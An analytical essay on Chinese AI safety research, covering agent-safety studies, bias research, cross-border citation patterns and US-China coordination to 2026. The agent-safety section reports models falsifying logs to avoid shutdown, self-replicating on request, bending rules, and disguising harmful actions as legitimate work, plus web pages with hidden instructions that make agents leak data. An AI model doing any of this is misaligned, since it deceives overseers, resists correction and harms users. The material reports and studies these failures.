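A Fudan group had reached a more alarming conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). It told two open models, connected to software tools, to make working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine. This need not contradict the less alarming finding, since copying itself on request, on a computer that already holds the necessary files, is much easier for a model than escaping from a secured computer. Whether a model is judged to have crossed a red line can depend as much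 on how the group defines the line as on what the model does.

Results from 2025 are also a poor guide to current models. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that its own monitoring showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### Agent safety after OpenClaw

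The software agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, prompting a series of official warnings. On February 5, the industry ministry warned of security risks in certain versions. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plugins and of web pages with hidden instructions that could make the agent leak data. According to AI Safety in China, the Ministry of State Security also published guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase drew over a million views on one social network.

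Researchers were already working on agents, but the subject had become urgent. Tsinghua and Ant Group produced their framework, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute published a tool for auditing OpenClaw's security. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a flood of papers on agents in general by late April.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, tested ten leading models on tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some falsified logs when they seemed likely to be shut down, and others bent rules to benefit the person they were serving. Better reasoning didn't reduce the misbehavior but made it more open, with models justifying their violations instead of scheming to get around the rules.

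The agents had no honest way to complete the task in these situations, so 65% isn't an estimate of how often they misbehave in normal use. But an agent that always stopped and reported the problem would have scored zero, and most of the models scored far above that.

Building such situations by hand is slow. *AutoControl Arena*, from the team of Yang Min, dean of computer science at Fudan, automates the work. Ordinary code runs the files, databases and tools, which have to behave consistently, and a language model writes the conversations and other changing content. In these tests, weaker agents mostly caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised harmful actions as legitimate work. If that pattern holds, checks that catch today's mistakes could miss harm that more capable agents disguise.

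Two other projects deal with agents in operation. Shanghai AI Lab's AgentDoG is a monitor that identifies where a risk came from and how the agent went wrong. The lab released it in versions of 4 to 8 billion parameters, along with a test set of 500 interactions that people had checked. AgentDoG diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading general models at the time. Tianjin University's AIR detects an incident after it happens, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time at each stage.

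Chinese groups also study attacks on agents, and much of this research is about malicious plugins. One general finding is that current filters catch openly malicious instructions but miss those that look like a normal step in the agent's work.

### Bias research

Research on AI bias is one of the few areas where Chinese and Western output can be compared on the same measure. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) sorted 692 papers into five subjects. The table shows China's share of each subject and the approximate number of Chinese-led papers, estimated from the first-author share.

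| Subject | Papers | China's share, all authors | China's share, first authors | Papers led from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fairness | 319 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 4 |
| Language models and language technology | 151 | 19.1% | 17.2% | 26 |
| Health | 115 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 5 |
| Recommender systems | 69 | 19.1% | 17.4% | 12 |

General fairness research covers definitions of fairness and ways to reduce bias that apply to any kind of system. American institutions had 55.4% of authors in this area and 58.3% of first authors. Chinese institutions led four of the general fairness papers. They led 51 papers in the whole collection, about 7%, and at that rate they would have led about 24 in this area.

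The choice of sources probably exaggerates the gap. The collection includes the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where American researchers are prominent and much of the work is on general questions. But incomplete coverage of Chinese papers can't fully explain the gap, because China's share of papers on language models in the same collection is more than ten times as high.

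Chinese regulation also lists bias among the official risks. General fairness research grew partly out of American controversies, such as software that overestimated the risk of Black defendants reoffending. Chinese researchers may have had less reason to enter that debate, and fewer chances to study comparable decisions by their own courts and police. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that Chinese research favors technical work and generative AI over the foundations of fairness. This matters because other subjects borrow their definitions and tests from general fairness research, and a definition developed around American categories may miss the kinds of discrimination that matter in China.

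### Interpretability, scalable oversight and theory

Concordia AI's count for interpretability is low partly because its list excludes research on small models. Much interpretability research uses these models, whose inner workings are easier to study. By 2026, there was also more Chinese interpretability work on large models. Shanghai AI Lab studied the internal origins of moral indifference in language models, and Peking University researchers looked for safety mechanisms that survive inside a model after further training.

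Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Concordia AI described the Chinese work as "preliminary" in 2024 and gave Peking University's weak-to-strong correction as an example. The Renmin experiments are also scalable oversight research. Process reward models and reward models that write judgments arguably are too, but their developers usually present them as ways to improve reasoning, so a search for "scalable oversight" would miss them.

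Theoretical work seems even scarcer. One exception is Peking University's argument, based on compression, for why safety training wears off. There is little sign of Chinese research on more abstract questions, such as when a capable agent would accept being shut down.

No one seems to have applied Concordia AI's categories to Western papers, so this comparison is a judgment. Interpretability and scalable oversight look much larger in the US and Britain, where companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams for them and charities pay for independent work. The difference looks much smaller for harmful-content tests, training methods and agent safety.

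### Why these problems and not others

Regulation explains the early work best. Companies have to deal with content rules before they can launch a chatbot, and Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that politically sensitive output is a more immediate worry for developers than any future danger. Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank focused on competition with China. But regulation doesn't explain the gap in interpretability research, because the Chinese government says it wants interpretability. The foreign minister called for better interpretability in 2024, and the action plan released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025 called for more investment in it, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports.

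Publication incentives explain the pattern better. Graduate students do most of the experiments and need papers for their careers. A benchmark or a change to a training algorithm can produce clear results within months, whereas a student could spend a year studying the internals of a neural network and find nothing. Most of the main frontier safety groups are at universities, so these incentives have a strong influence. Publication incentives can't be the full explanation either, because Western universities also reward publication.

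Testing whether reinforcement learning produces deception in a very large model takes more computing power than most university groups have. Mathematical theory and interpretability work on small models need much less, so a shortage of chips can't be the main reason Chinese groups neglect them. These groups also have good access to strong open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which makes some kinds of interpretability work easier than it would be with a closed American model.

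The most distinctive difference may be the lack of money for people outside established institutions. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino argues that limited philanthropy and a lack of full-time jobs leave independent safety researchers with few options. According to EconoTimes, he describes them as having "basically no money". Foreign charities can't easily fund them, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must go through the partner's bank account. Commercial safety companies have to study what customers will pay for, which often means compliance.

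The available figures don't show how large the shortage is. Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has separated out the amount for AI safety. Still, Corvino's argument fits the mix of subjects that Chinese safety research covers. In the West, small nonprofits have funded speculative work that companies had no immediate use for and that academic conferences were slow to accept. A Chinese researcher with such an idea would probably need a university post first, and would then face the usual pressure to publish.

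### Is frontier safety language meant for Western readers?

A skeptic could argue that Chinese researchers turned to frontier safety to impress foreigners. Chinese groups publish these papers in English, often at international conferences, and terms such as "deceptive alignment" came from Western researchers. Using such terms may help a paper get accepted or cited. Concordia AI, which has done much to publicize the work, briefed Western think tanks and shared its first report with participants in the 2023 UK safety summit.

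Priorities inside China partly support the skeptic's view. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT, the state think tank that tests AI models, ranks the risk of losing control of very capable AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. Lee finds that people concerned with frontier risk have much less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies. Companies also rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports them for only 31 of 857 model releases.

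Frontier risks also appear in Chinese documents written mainly for Chinese companies and officials, which suggests that the concern is not just a performance for foreigners. In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. The next month, the country's main body for AI safety standards set up a dedicated working group under the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who called at its first meeting for preparing for frontier risks. Two groups of legal scholars have written about extreme risks in their work on a possible national AI law.

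Chinese officials also appear to take some AI risks seriously without trying to please Western safety advocates. When American AI leaders renewed calls to slow development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". That same month, the country's cyberspace regulator recognized loss of control and AI-related biological risks in its latest governance framework.

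Some researchers surely choose fashionable terms to reach an international audience, as researchers everywhere do, but the domestic evidence makes it unlikely that this explains most of the shift. It is weaker evidence that these risks are a priority, because adding a risk to a benchmark takes little effort. CAICT announced tests for the first half of 2026 that covered only some of the new categories, and it was unclear when it would test the rest.

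## Who cites whom across the two literatures

Chinese groups publish most of their alignment research in English, so Western researchers can read it, and citations are the most obvious evidence of whether they do. No one seems to have published a study of citations between Chinese and Western alignment papers, but two studies from 2026 cover wider fields. The reference lists of individual papers also give some idea of what each side takes from the other.

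### Why raw citation counts mislead

A country that publishes more papers will usually receive more citations, even if nobody thinks its work is especially good. Raw counts also favor older papers and large research communities. A fairer measure is citation preference, which compares the citations a country receives with the number it would receive if researchers elsewhere chose papers without regard to country:

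citation preference of A for B = B's share of A's citations / B's share of the papers A could have cited

Suppose researchers in country B wrote 40% of the citable papers but receive 20% of the citations in country A's papers. The ratio is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, so researchers in A cite B's papers half as often as expected from B's share of the citable papers. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference.

It is hard to decide which papers A could have cited. If there are 100 papers, 40 of them from B, but 20 of B's appeared too late for A to cite, then B wrote only 20 of the 80 citable papers, or 25%. Excluding the late papers raises the ratio to 0.8, although A's citations are the same. This matters for China because its output has grown so fast that many of its papers are new.

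Researchers also tend to cite work from their own country, which pushes the ratio for every foreign country below 1. A low American ratio for China therefore means little without a comparison to the American ratio for another foreign country, such as Germany.

### All of science, 2000 to 2022

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, estimated these preferences from 39.35 million publications in 95 countries. They linked each publication to its authors' cities and removed self-citations. Their model predicts the number of citations from city i to city j:

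expected citations = α · f(t) · nᵢ · nⱼ · θⱼ · C / d^β

The two n terms are the numbers of papers from each city, θⱼ measures how readily city j's papers attract citations in general, and d is the distance between the cities. The function f(t) adjusts for the number of years between the two papers, and α sets the overall rate. C is the citing country's preference for the cited country. If the rest of the formula gives 1,000 citations and C is 0.5, the predicted number is 500.

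Most countries preferred to cite their own research, and most also favored American work. Among the six countries most active in research, China and Japan were the least cited relative to the model's predictions. Chinese papers tended to cite American papers, but American papers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese ones. The pattern was similar across disciplines.

Distance explains almost none of this. The largest estimate of β for citations was about 0.02, so doubling the distance between two cities reduces the expected citations between them by about 1.4%. For collaboration, β had reached 0.48 by 2022, which means doubling the distance reduces expected joint papers by about 28%.

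Other countries also cited China less than the model predicted, so political rivalry with the US isn't a sufficient explanation either. Their preference for Chinese work rose over the period but stayed below average. Wu and colleagues suggest possible causes, including the dominance of English, old academic habits and geopolitics, but didn't test them separately.

They also followed 8,179 researchers who moved between countries. The researchers soon worked mainly with people in their new country, but their citation patterns changed much less. Where a researcher currently works seems to affect citations less than it affects collaboration.

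The size of China's disadvantage is less certain than its direction. The formula multiplies θⱼ by C, so halving θ for every Chinese city and doubling every country's preference for China would give the same predictions, with small offsetting changes for other countries. The model's starting assumptions therefore partly determine whether a low citation count lowers the estimate for the cities or for the country. Some of the asymmetry could reflect how often everyone cites American and Chinese cities, rather than how researchers in the two countries treat each other's work.

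The study's most serious limitation for this subject is that it includes only journal articles, while most of the important work on reward models appears at conferences or on arXiv. The study also reports no separate result for AI, and it counts every citation equally, whether the citing paper builds on the work or mentions it once in a list.

### AI research, 1990 to 2021

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) asked whether AI research is splitting into an American and a Chinese bloc. They collected 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and another 1.24 million papers that cited them.

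Raw counts of joint papers can hide how much a link matters to each country. In 2021, France had 198 joint papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia. But France accounted for about 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5% of Italy's, so the link mattered more to Tunisia.

To correct for size, they generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, each country in these networks has the same number of partners and the same total number of links as in reality, but the links are otherwise random. Such a baseline is called a null model. The score for a pair of countries is

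z = (observed links − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

If the random networks average 100 links between two countries with a standard deviation of 100, 300 observed links give a z-score of 2, the threshold Gallo and colleagues use for a significant collaboration. Fifty links would give a z-score of −0.5.

Since 2008, China and the US have collaborated with and cited each other more than any other pair of countries, and both counts kept rising. But they rose more slowly than the null model predicted, so the z-score fell. From 2017 to 2021, the US had significant collaborations with 46 countries and China with 17, but their link with each other was not significant. Two other ways of randomizing the networks also showed the two countries moving apart.

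Other countries did not divide neatly into two camps:

- The United Kingdom and Germany moved closer to the US and away from China.
- India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved closer to China and away from the US.
- France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

These groups describe the direction of change, not the strength of the ties. India still had significant collaboration with the US even as it moved away. Some placements also depend on the null model. Australia moved closer only to China in the main analysis, but to both China and the US in one of the alternatives.

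The study can't show which country under-cites the other, because it adds citations in both directions. Suppose the null model predicts 100 citations each way. If Chinese papers cite American papers 110 times and American papers cite Chinese papers 30 times, the total is 140 instead of 200. The two countries then appear less connected than expected, even though Chinese papers cite American work more than expected. The falling score for China and the US is therefore compatible with the one-sided pattern that Wu and colleagues found in science as a whole.

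The null model also does not account for subject matter. If Chinese groups worked mostly on computer vision and American groups on language, they would cite each other less even without any political reason. A study limited to reward modeling would avoid much of this problem because its papers would share a subject.

The AI papers end in 2021, before InstructGPT, ChatGPT, and every Chinese alignment paper discussed in the earlier sections. Neither study isolates alignment research, so they give reason to expect an imbalance in the field but don't measure one.

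### Safety and ethics papers at conferences

A third study covers relevant papers but doesn't analyze them by country. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including ACL, NeurIPS and ICLR, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or ethics. Their safety keywords include "human feedback", "process supervision" and "reward hacking", so the collection should contain many papers on reward models.

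Researchers classified papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and examined who had co-written papers. About 83% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. This is good evidence that the two communities are partly separate.

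The paper's claim that a few people connect the communities is weaker. The 5% of authors with the most connections lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but shuffling the labels only lowered the figure to 86.4%. Most co-authorship networks depend heavily on a few prolific people, so this result has little to do with the divide.

Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations because they considered citations a noisy measure of intellectual influence. They don't report results by country, and two groups that never write together may still read each other closely. But the division between safety and ethics could affect a comparison of countries. Chinese institutions publish very little general fairness research, so an American ethics paper may cite few Chinese papers because few exist on its subject. Researchers who combined safety and ethics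 papers could mistake this shortage for neglect.

### What five Chinese papers cite

Reading reference lists shows what a citation is for, which the large studies can't. The table describes five well-known papers from earlier sections. The sample is small and hand-picked, and three of the papers come from the same Peking University group, so it can't represent Chinese alignment research in general.

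| Work | Western methods and theory | Western data, models and tests | Western sources of motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Alignment* survey, Ji and colleagues | RLHF, debate between AI systems, interpretability | Reviews them but runs no experiments | Arguments about power-seeking and extinction |
| *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues | RLHF, PPO, constrained reinforcement learning | Anthropic's adversarial prompts, Stanford's Alpaca data, Meta's LLaMA | Lists of harms from language models, a paper on extreme risks |
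| *Secrets of RLHF* Part I, Zheng and colleagues | InstructGPT, PPO and earlier tests of its settings | LLaMA, public English preference data | OpenAI's plan for general AI |
| DeepSeek-GRM, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* | Anthropic's use of written principles | Google's Gemma 2, the RewardBench test | Gains from using more computation when a model answers |
| *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues | Information theory, research on language models as compressors | Movie reviews from IMDb | Evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training |

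All five papers rely heavily on Western work. *Safe RLHF* cites 56 works, only four of them from Chinese institutions, including BeaverTails, by the same group. *Secrets of RLHF* Part I cites 40, about four of them Chinese. But both papers date from 2023, when there was little Chinese research on RLHF to cite, so the low shares don't show a preference for Western papers. The DeepSeek-GRM paper, from 2025, could draw on Chinese work such as GRPO, UltraFeedback and the RMB benchmark.

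The survey differs most from the others in the kinds of sources it uses. It cites at least four posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss alignment, including posts on the problems of using debate to supervise AI systems. It also cites blogs and books, including *Global Catastrophic Risks* and Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Neither *Safe RLHF* nor *Secrets of RLHF* cites forum posts. *Safe RLHF* cites textbooks on decision processes, and *Secrets of RLHF* cites a Chinese reinforcement learning textbook and a blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman.

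The difference arises partly because a survey needs to cover debates that an experimental paper can leave out. Co-authors at British and American universities may also have brought some of the forum literature into the survey. Treating the survey as purely Chinese would therefore exaggerate how widely Chinese groups read the forums.

### Using a tool and engaging with an argument

A paper that trains LLaMA cites Meta for the model, but it need not discuss anything Meta's researchers believe. A paper engages with an argument only if it tests it, disputes it or builds on its reasoning. The five papers contain both kinds of citation.

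The clearest disagreement is in *Secrets of RLHF*. Anthropic's researchers had used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001 and found that it made little difference. Zheng and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 and found the penalty essential. Their result for reward scaling also differed from that of an earlier American study of PPO.

DeepSeek adapted an idea from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method in which people write principles to guide a model's judgments. DeepSeek first tested whether models could write useful principles of their own. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o's own principles did not help (75.9% correct, against 76.1% without them). When the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct judgments, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.8% and Gemma 2's rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. The problem seemed to be choosing good principles, so DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-GRM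 to write better ones.

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, by the Peking University group, takes up a theoretical question from Western research about whether alignment training changes a model deeply or only on the surface. The survey goes further into arguments about extreme risk, following the researcher Richard Ngo's reasoning that developers may build superintelligent systems, that these systems may pursue large-scale goals, which may conflict with human intentions, and that people may then lose control of the future.

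Other citations engage much less with the work they cite. The DeepSeek-GRM paper cites an OpenAI study of monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior as an example of using a generative reward model to adjust rewards. The OpenAI study's title also refers to "the risks of promoting obfuscation", the danger that models trained this way will learn to hide their intentions. That warning is arguably the study's most important point for safety, but the sentence citing the study only concerns the technique. A citation count would treat this citation the same as Zheng and colleagues' detailed disagreement with Anthropic.

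### Western use of Chinese data, algorithms and models

Western groups have adopted several Chinese tools. In 2023, the American company Hugging Face trained a chatbot called Zephyr with DPO on UltraFeedback, Tsinghua's collection of GPT-4 judgments. The Allen Institute for AI used the same data for its Tülu 2 models. Such work can be hard to assign to a country. Zephyr, for example, is a French base model, Mistral-7B, that an American company trained on a Chinese dataset labeled by an American model.

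GRPO spread further after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. Hugging Face included it in TRL, its widely used library for training language models, and the Allen Institute used it for a version of its open model OLMo 2. Skywork's reward models became common baselines, although they were built on American base models.

Using a model as a baseline involves more engagement than using a library, because the comparison can reveal a weakness. In DeepSeek's own comparison, an early Skywork model scores 94.1 on RewardBench but averages only 66.9 across four sets of tests. Even so, a paper can compare scores without discussing why another group thinks its approach is right, just as someone can train a model with GRPO without considering DeepSeek's argument that trained reward models invite reward hacking.

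Some Western groups have read Chinese work more closely. Argilla, a Spanish data company, inspected UltraFeedback and found that some poor answers had very high overall scores, so it used the averages of the separate criteria to train its own model, Notus. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a group led from the University of Washington trained one of Alibaba's Qwen math models with GRPO and gave it random rewards. The model's accuracy on a math test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards mostly failed to improve other model families. A higher score may therefore not mean that the model learned from the reward, which challenges a common reading of reasoning research, including much Chinese work that uses Qwen.

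These examples show that Western researchers use Chinese alignment tools and sometimes examine them carefully, but not how often they do either. Citations may also undercount this use, since someone who trains with GRPO through TRL may cite only TRL, or nothing.

### What a citation study of reward modeling would need

A proper study could select papers by the same rule used for a publication count, but it should include preprints and company reports as well as conference papers. It would also have to merge versions of the same paper, so that citations to a preprint and to its later conference version are not counted as citations to two papers.

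Researchers would then compare each citation with the papers available at the time on the same narrow subject. For a 2025 American paper on length bias, the baseline should be pre-2025 Chinese work on length bias, not all Chinese AI research. The study should report citations in each direction separately and exclude self-citations. It would also need a rule for papers with authors in both countries, since the Peking University survey could otherwise count as Chinese researchers citing Western work or as Western researchers citing other Western researchers.

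Britain, Canada and Singapore would make useful comparisons. If British papers cite Chinese reward modeling research as rarely as American papers do, the explanation probably isn't specific to US-China relations.

Classifying the purpose of each citation would take the most work. Readers who don't know the authors' countries could mark whether the cited work supplies a tool, data, a baseline, a motivation, or a claim that the paper tests or disputes. Two people should classify some of the same citations to check that the categories are clear. At about 50 references per paper, 300 papers would contain 15,000 citations, so the researchers would probably have to classify a random sample. They should also search code and model descriptions for tools that the papers don't cite.

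## What the research means for international coordination, 2023 to 2026

Researchers in China and the West use each other's preference data, training algorithms and models without needing an agreement between governments. Cooperation on AI safety has come more slowly. Scientists from both sides began meeting regularly in 2023, and the American and Chinese governments set up a new AI dialogue in 2026.

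### From scientists' meetings to government talks

Yoshua Bengio of Mila in Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who both work in China. These are "Track II" meetings, where experts talk without representing their governments. At a meeting in Venice, participants proposed joint work on ways to verify claims about AI systems, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). An older Track II dialogue, between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution in Washington, covers AI and national security. Its organizers credit mutual interest, rather than mutual trust, with keeping it going (*From Geneva*, Brookings, 2026).

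The China AI Safety and Development Association followed in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Its leaders include Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association had no staff or budget of its own in 2025 and mainly represented China in international discussions.

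Singapore held scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and each led to a "Singapore Consensus", a list of research priorities. Casper and Mindermann wrote the second, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, but they took part as individuals, so the text doesn't commit their employers to anything.

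Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at organizations in China. One is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, a co-author of PRIME. The other contributors include Pan Xudong, who led Fudan's study of self-replicating models, and Shao Jing of Shanghai AI Lab, who worked on SALAD-Bench. The list doesn't include Yaodong Yang, whose Peking University group developed Safe RLHF, or anyone from DeepSeek. The Chinese researchers who took part mostly work on evaluation and governance, not reward models.

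Official talks have been less regular. The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November they agreed that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Direct contact on AI safety then stopped until President Trump visited China in May 2026, when both sides agreed to start a new dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that US and Chinese teams exchanged views on AI during trade consultations in September.

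After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement said "AI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which otherwise nearly match. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the governments were still developing the channel in mid-November and also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

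Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Jacques Thibodeau, writing as jacquesthibs, notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that China's record of the meeting adds little detail.

### Training and specification in the Singapore text

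The 2026 Singapore text defines specification as a description of the behavior people want from a system, and validation as checking that both the description and the finished system meet people's needs. In these terms, a reward model is a specification learned from examples, and reward hacking shows where that specification failed to match what people needed.

Casper and Mindermann connect this research to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when their beliefs are harmful. They ask for ways to specify and validate behavior that would prevent and measure sycophancy. Preference training can contribute to this because a reward model trained on the choices of people who like agreement will reward agreement.

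The international agenda's training priorities are mostly about preventing misuse. They include filtering weapons-related and abusive material out of pretraining data, and making downloadable models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so that others can't easily train it back in. The Peking University group had also suggested filtering earlier.

The text also describes "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by working together. Casper and Mindermann find such areas in risk assessment, development and control, and their examples include some verification methods, risk management standards and risk evaluations. They don't list reward modeling, although parts of it might qualify.

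### Which research rivals can share

The Singapore text takes the idea of mutual interest partly from Bucknall and colleagues, who asked what could go wrong if rivals worked together on safety research. Such cooperation has precedents. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

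Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks. Joint research could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They rated four areas of research:

| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
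|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification here means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It is safer to share than evaluation because the partners can decide in advance what they will reveal. An evaluation may uncover unknown abilities, and the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also make the model more useful. The ratings cover only risks, so they don't show which area would bring the greatest benefit.

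Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as an example of safety research that also improves performance, citing Peking University's Safe RLHF paper. They don't rate reward modeling, but applying their criteria to it gives different results for different kinds of work.

The first risk is greatest for training algorithms such as GRPO, since they work with almost any reward. Once an algorithm is public, both sides can use it, but one that saves computing power could be worth more to the side with fewer chips.

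Tests of reward models look safer. A benchmark like RM-Bench contains no state secrets and doesn't require access to unreleased models. It could still advance capabilities somewhat, since a developer can use it to choose a better reward model. That puts it near the low end of the ratings for evaluations.

The risk of sharing preference data depends on its subject. Ranking insults by how offensive they are reveals nothing sensitive, while ranking instructions for making a pathogen requires expert knowledge and produces a dangerous dataset. A partner could also plant bad labels. In the BeaverTails dataset, 400 planted pairs would be about 0.1% of the harmlessness comparisons, and the annotators disagreed so often that a few hundred bad labels wouldn't stand out.

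Joint reinforcement learning on a company's unreleased model would carry all four risks. The partners would see the training recipe, its results and probably parts of the company's systems.

### Does shared research lead to cooperation?

Shared methods are one reason for optimism about coordination. Chinese and American groups train reward models with the same loss function and often test them on the same benchmarks, so they can compare results without first agreeing on definitions. They can also check each other's work without asking permission. Fudan researchers found doubtful labels in Anthropic's preference data, and a group led from the University of Washington found that random rewards could improve one of Alibaba's math models.

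The two sides also share testing tools. When Shanghai AI Lab tested models for severe risks in 2025, it used Inspect, software from the British government's AI safety institute. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the lab's results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were becoming more like American and British ones. Using the same software would make joint testing easier to arrange, though it isn't itself joint testing.

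Many Chinese and American researchers also work together directly. China became the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017 and still held that position in the data Bucknall and colleagues used, but most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

But the timing of events suggests that research ties do little to bring governments together. Between mid-2024 and mid-2026, the two governments had almost no direct contact on AI safety, even though GRPO spread through Western laboratories and Chinese groups continued to build on Western work. Shared methods may make cooperation easier only once governments already want it.

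### Objections and replies

Opponents of cooperation can argue that better reward methods make rivals more capable as well as safer. It is often hard to say whether such work is alignment or capability research, and the answer can depend on the reward. Supporters can reply that the main algorithms are already public, so discussing them reveals little. Opponents might answer that the most valuable knowledge isn't in the papers. DeepSeek published GRPO, for example, but a group trying to train a model of R1's size would still learn a lot from talking to the engineers who kept the training stable. This is a good reason to share tests and examples of failure before training recipes.

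Another objection is that university papers don't show what companies do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 Chinese releases from nine leading companies between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%). China Economic Review reports that just nine models (1.1%) had results available by launch and 813 had no safety disclosure at all. This count doesn't distinguish companies that test models privately and publish nothing from companies that don't test.

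The way the figure counts releases may also make the companies look worse than they are. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so many were presumably minor versions of models they had already tested. Still, the low number is a serious problem for cooperation because foreign partners can't rely on tests they can't see. Voluntary promises haven't solved this problem. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments, but DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was uneven too.

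Supporters can point out that companies and universities often write papers together, and that DeepSeek published safety results for R1. The research shows that Chinese institutions know how to run safety tests, but not how often companies use that knowledge, so publishing test results would be a useful thing to negotiate.

The state might not listen to academics even if companies did. AI Frontiers describes frontier safety as a secondary priority in China, behind AI development and economic growth. Supporters can reply that some of the scientists have access to officials and official language is changing. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese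 outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

The US government doesn't necessarily follow its scientists either. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Lee observes that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Limited academic influence is therefore a reason to expect little from scientific cooperation in either country, not just China.

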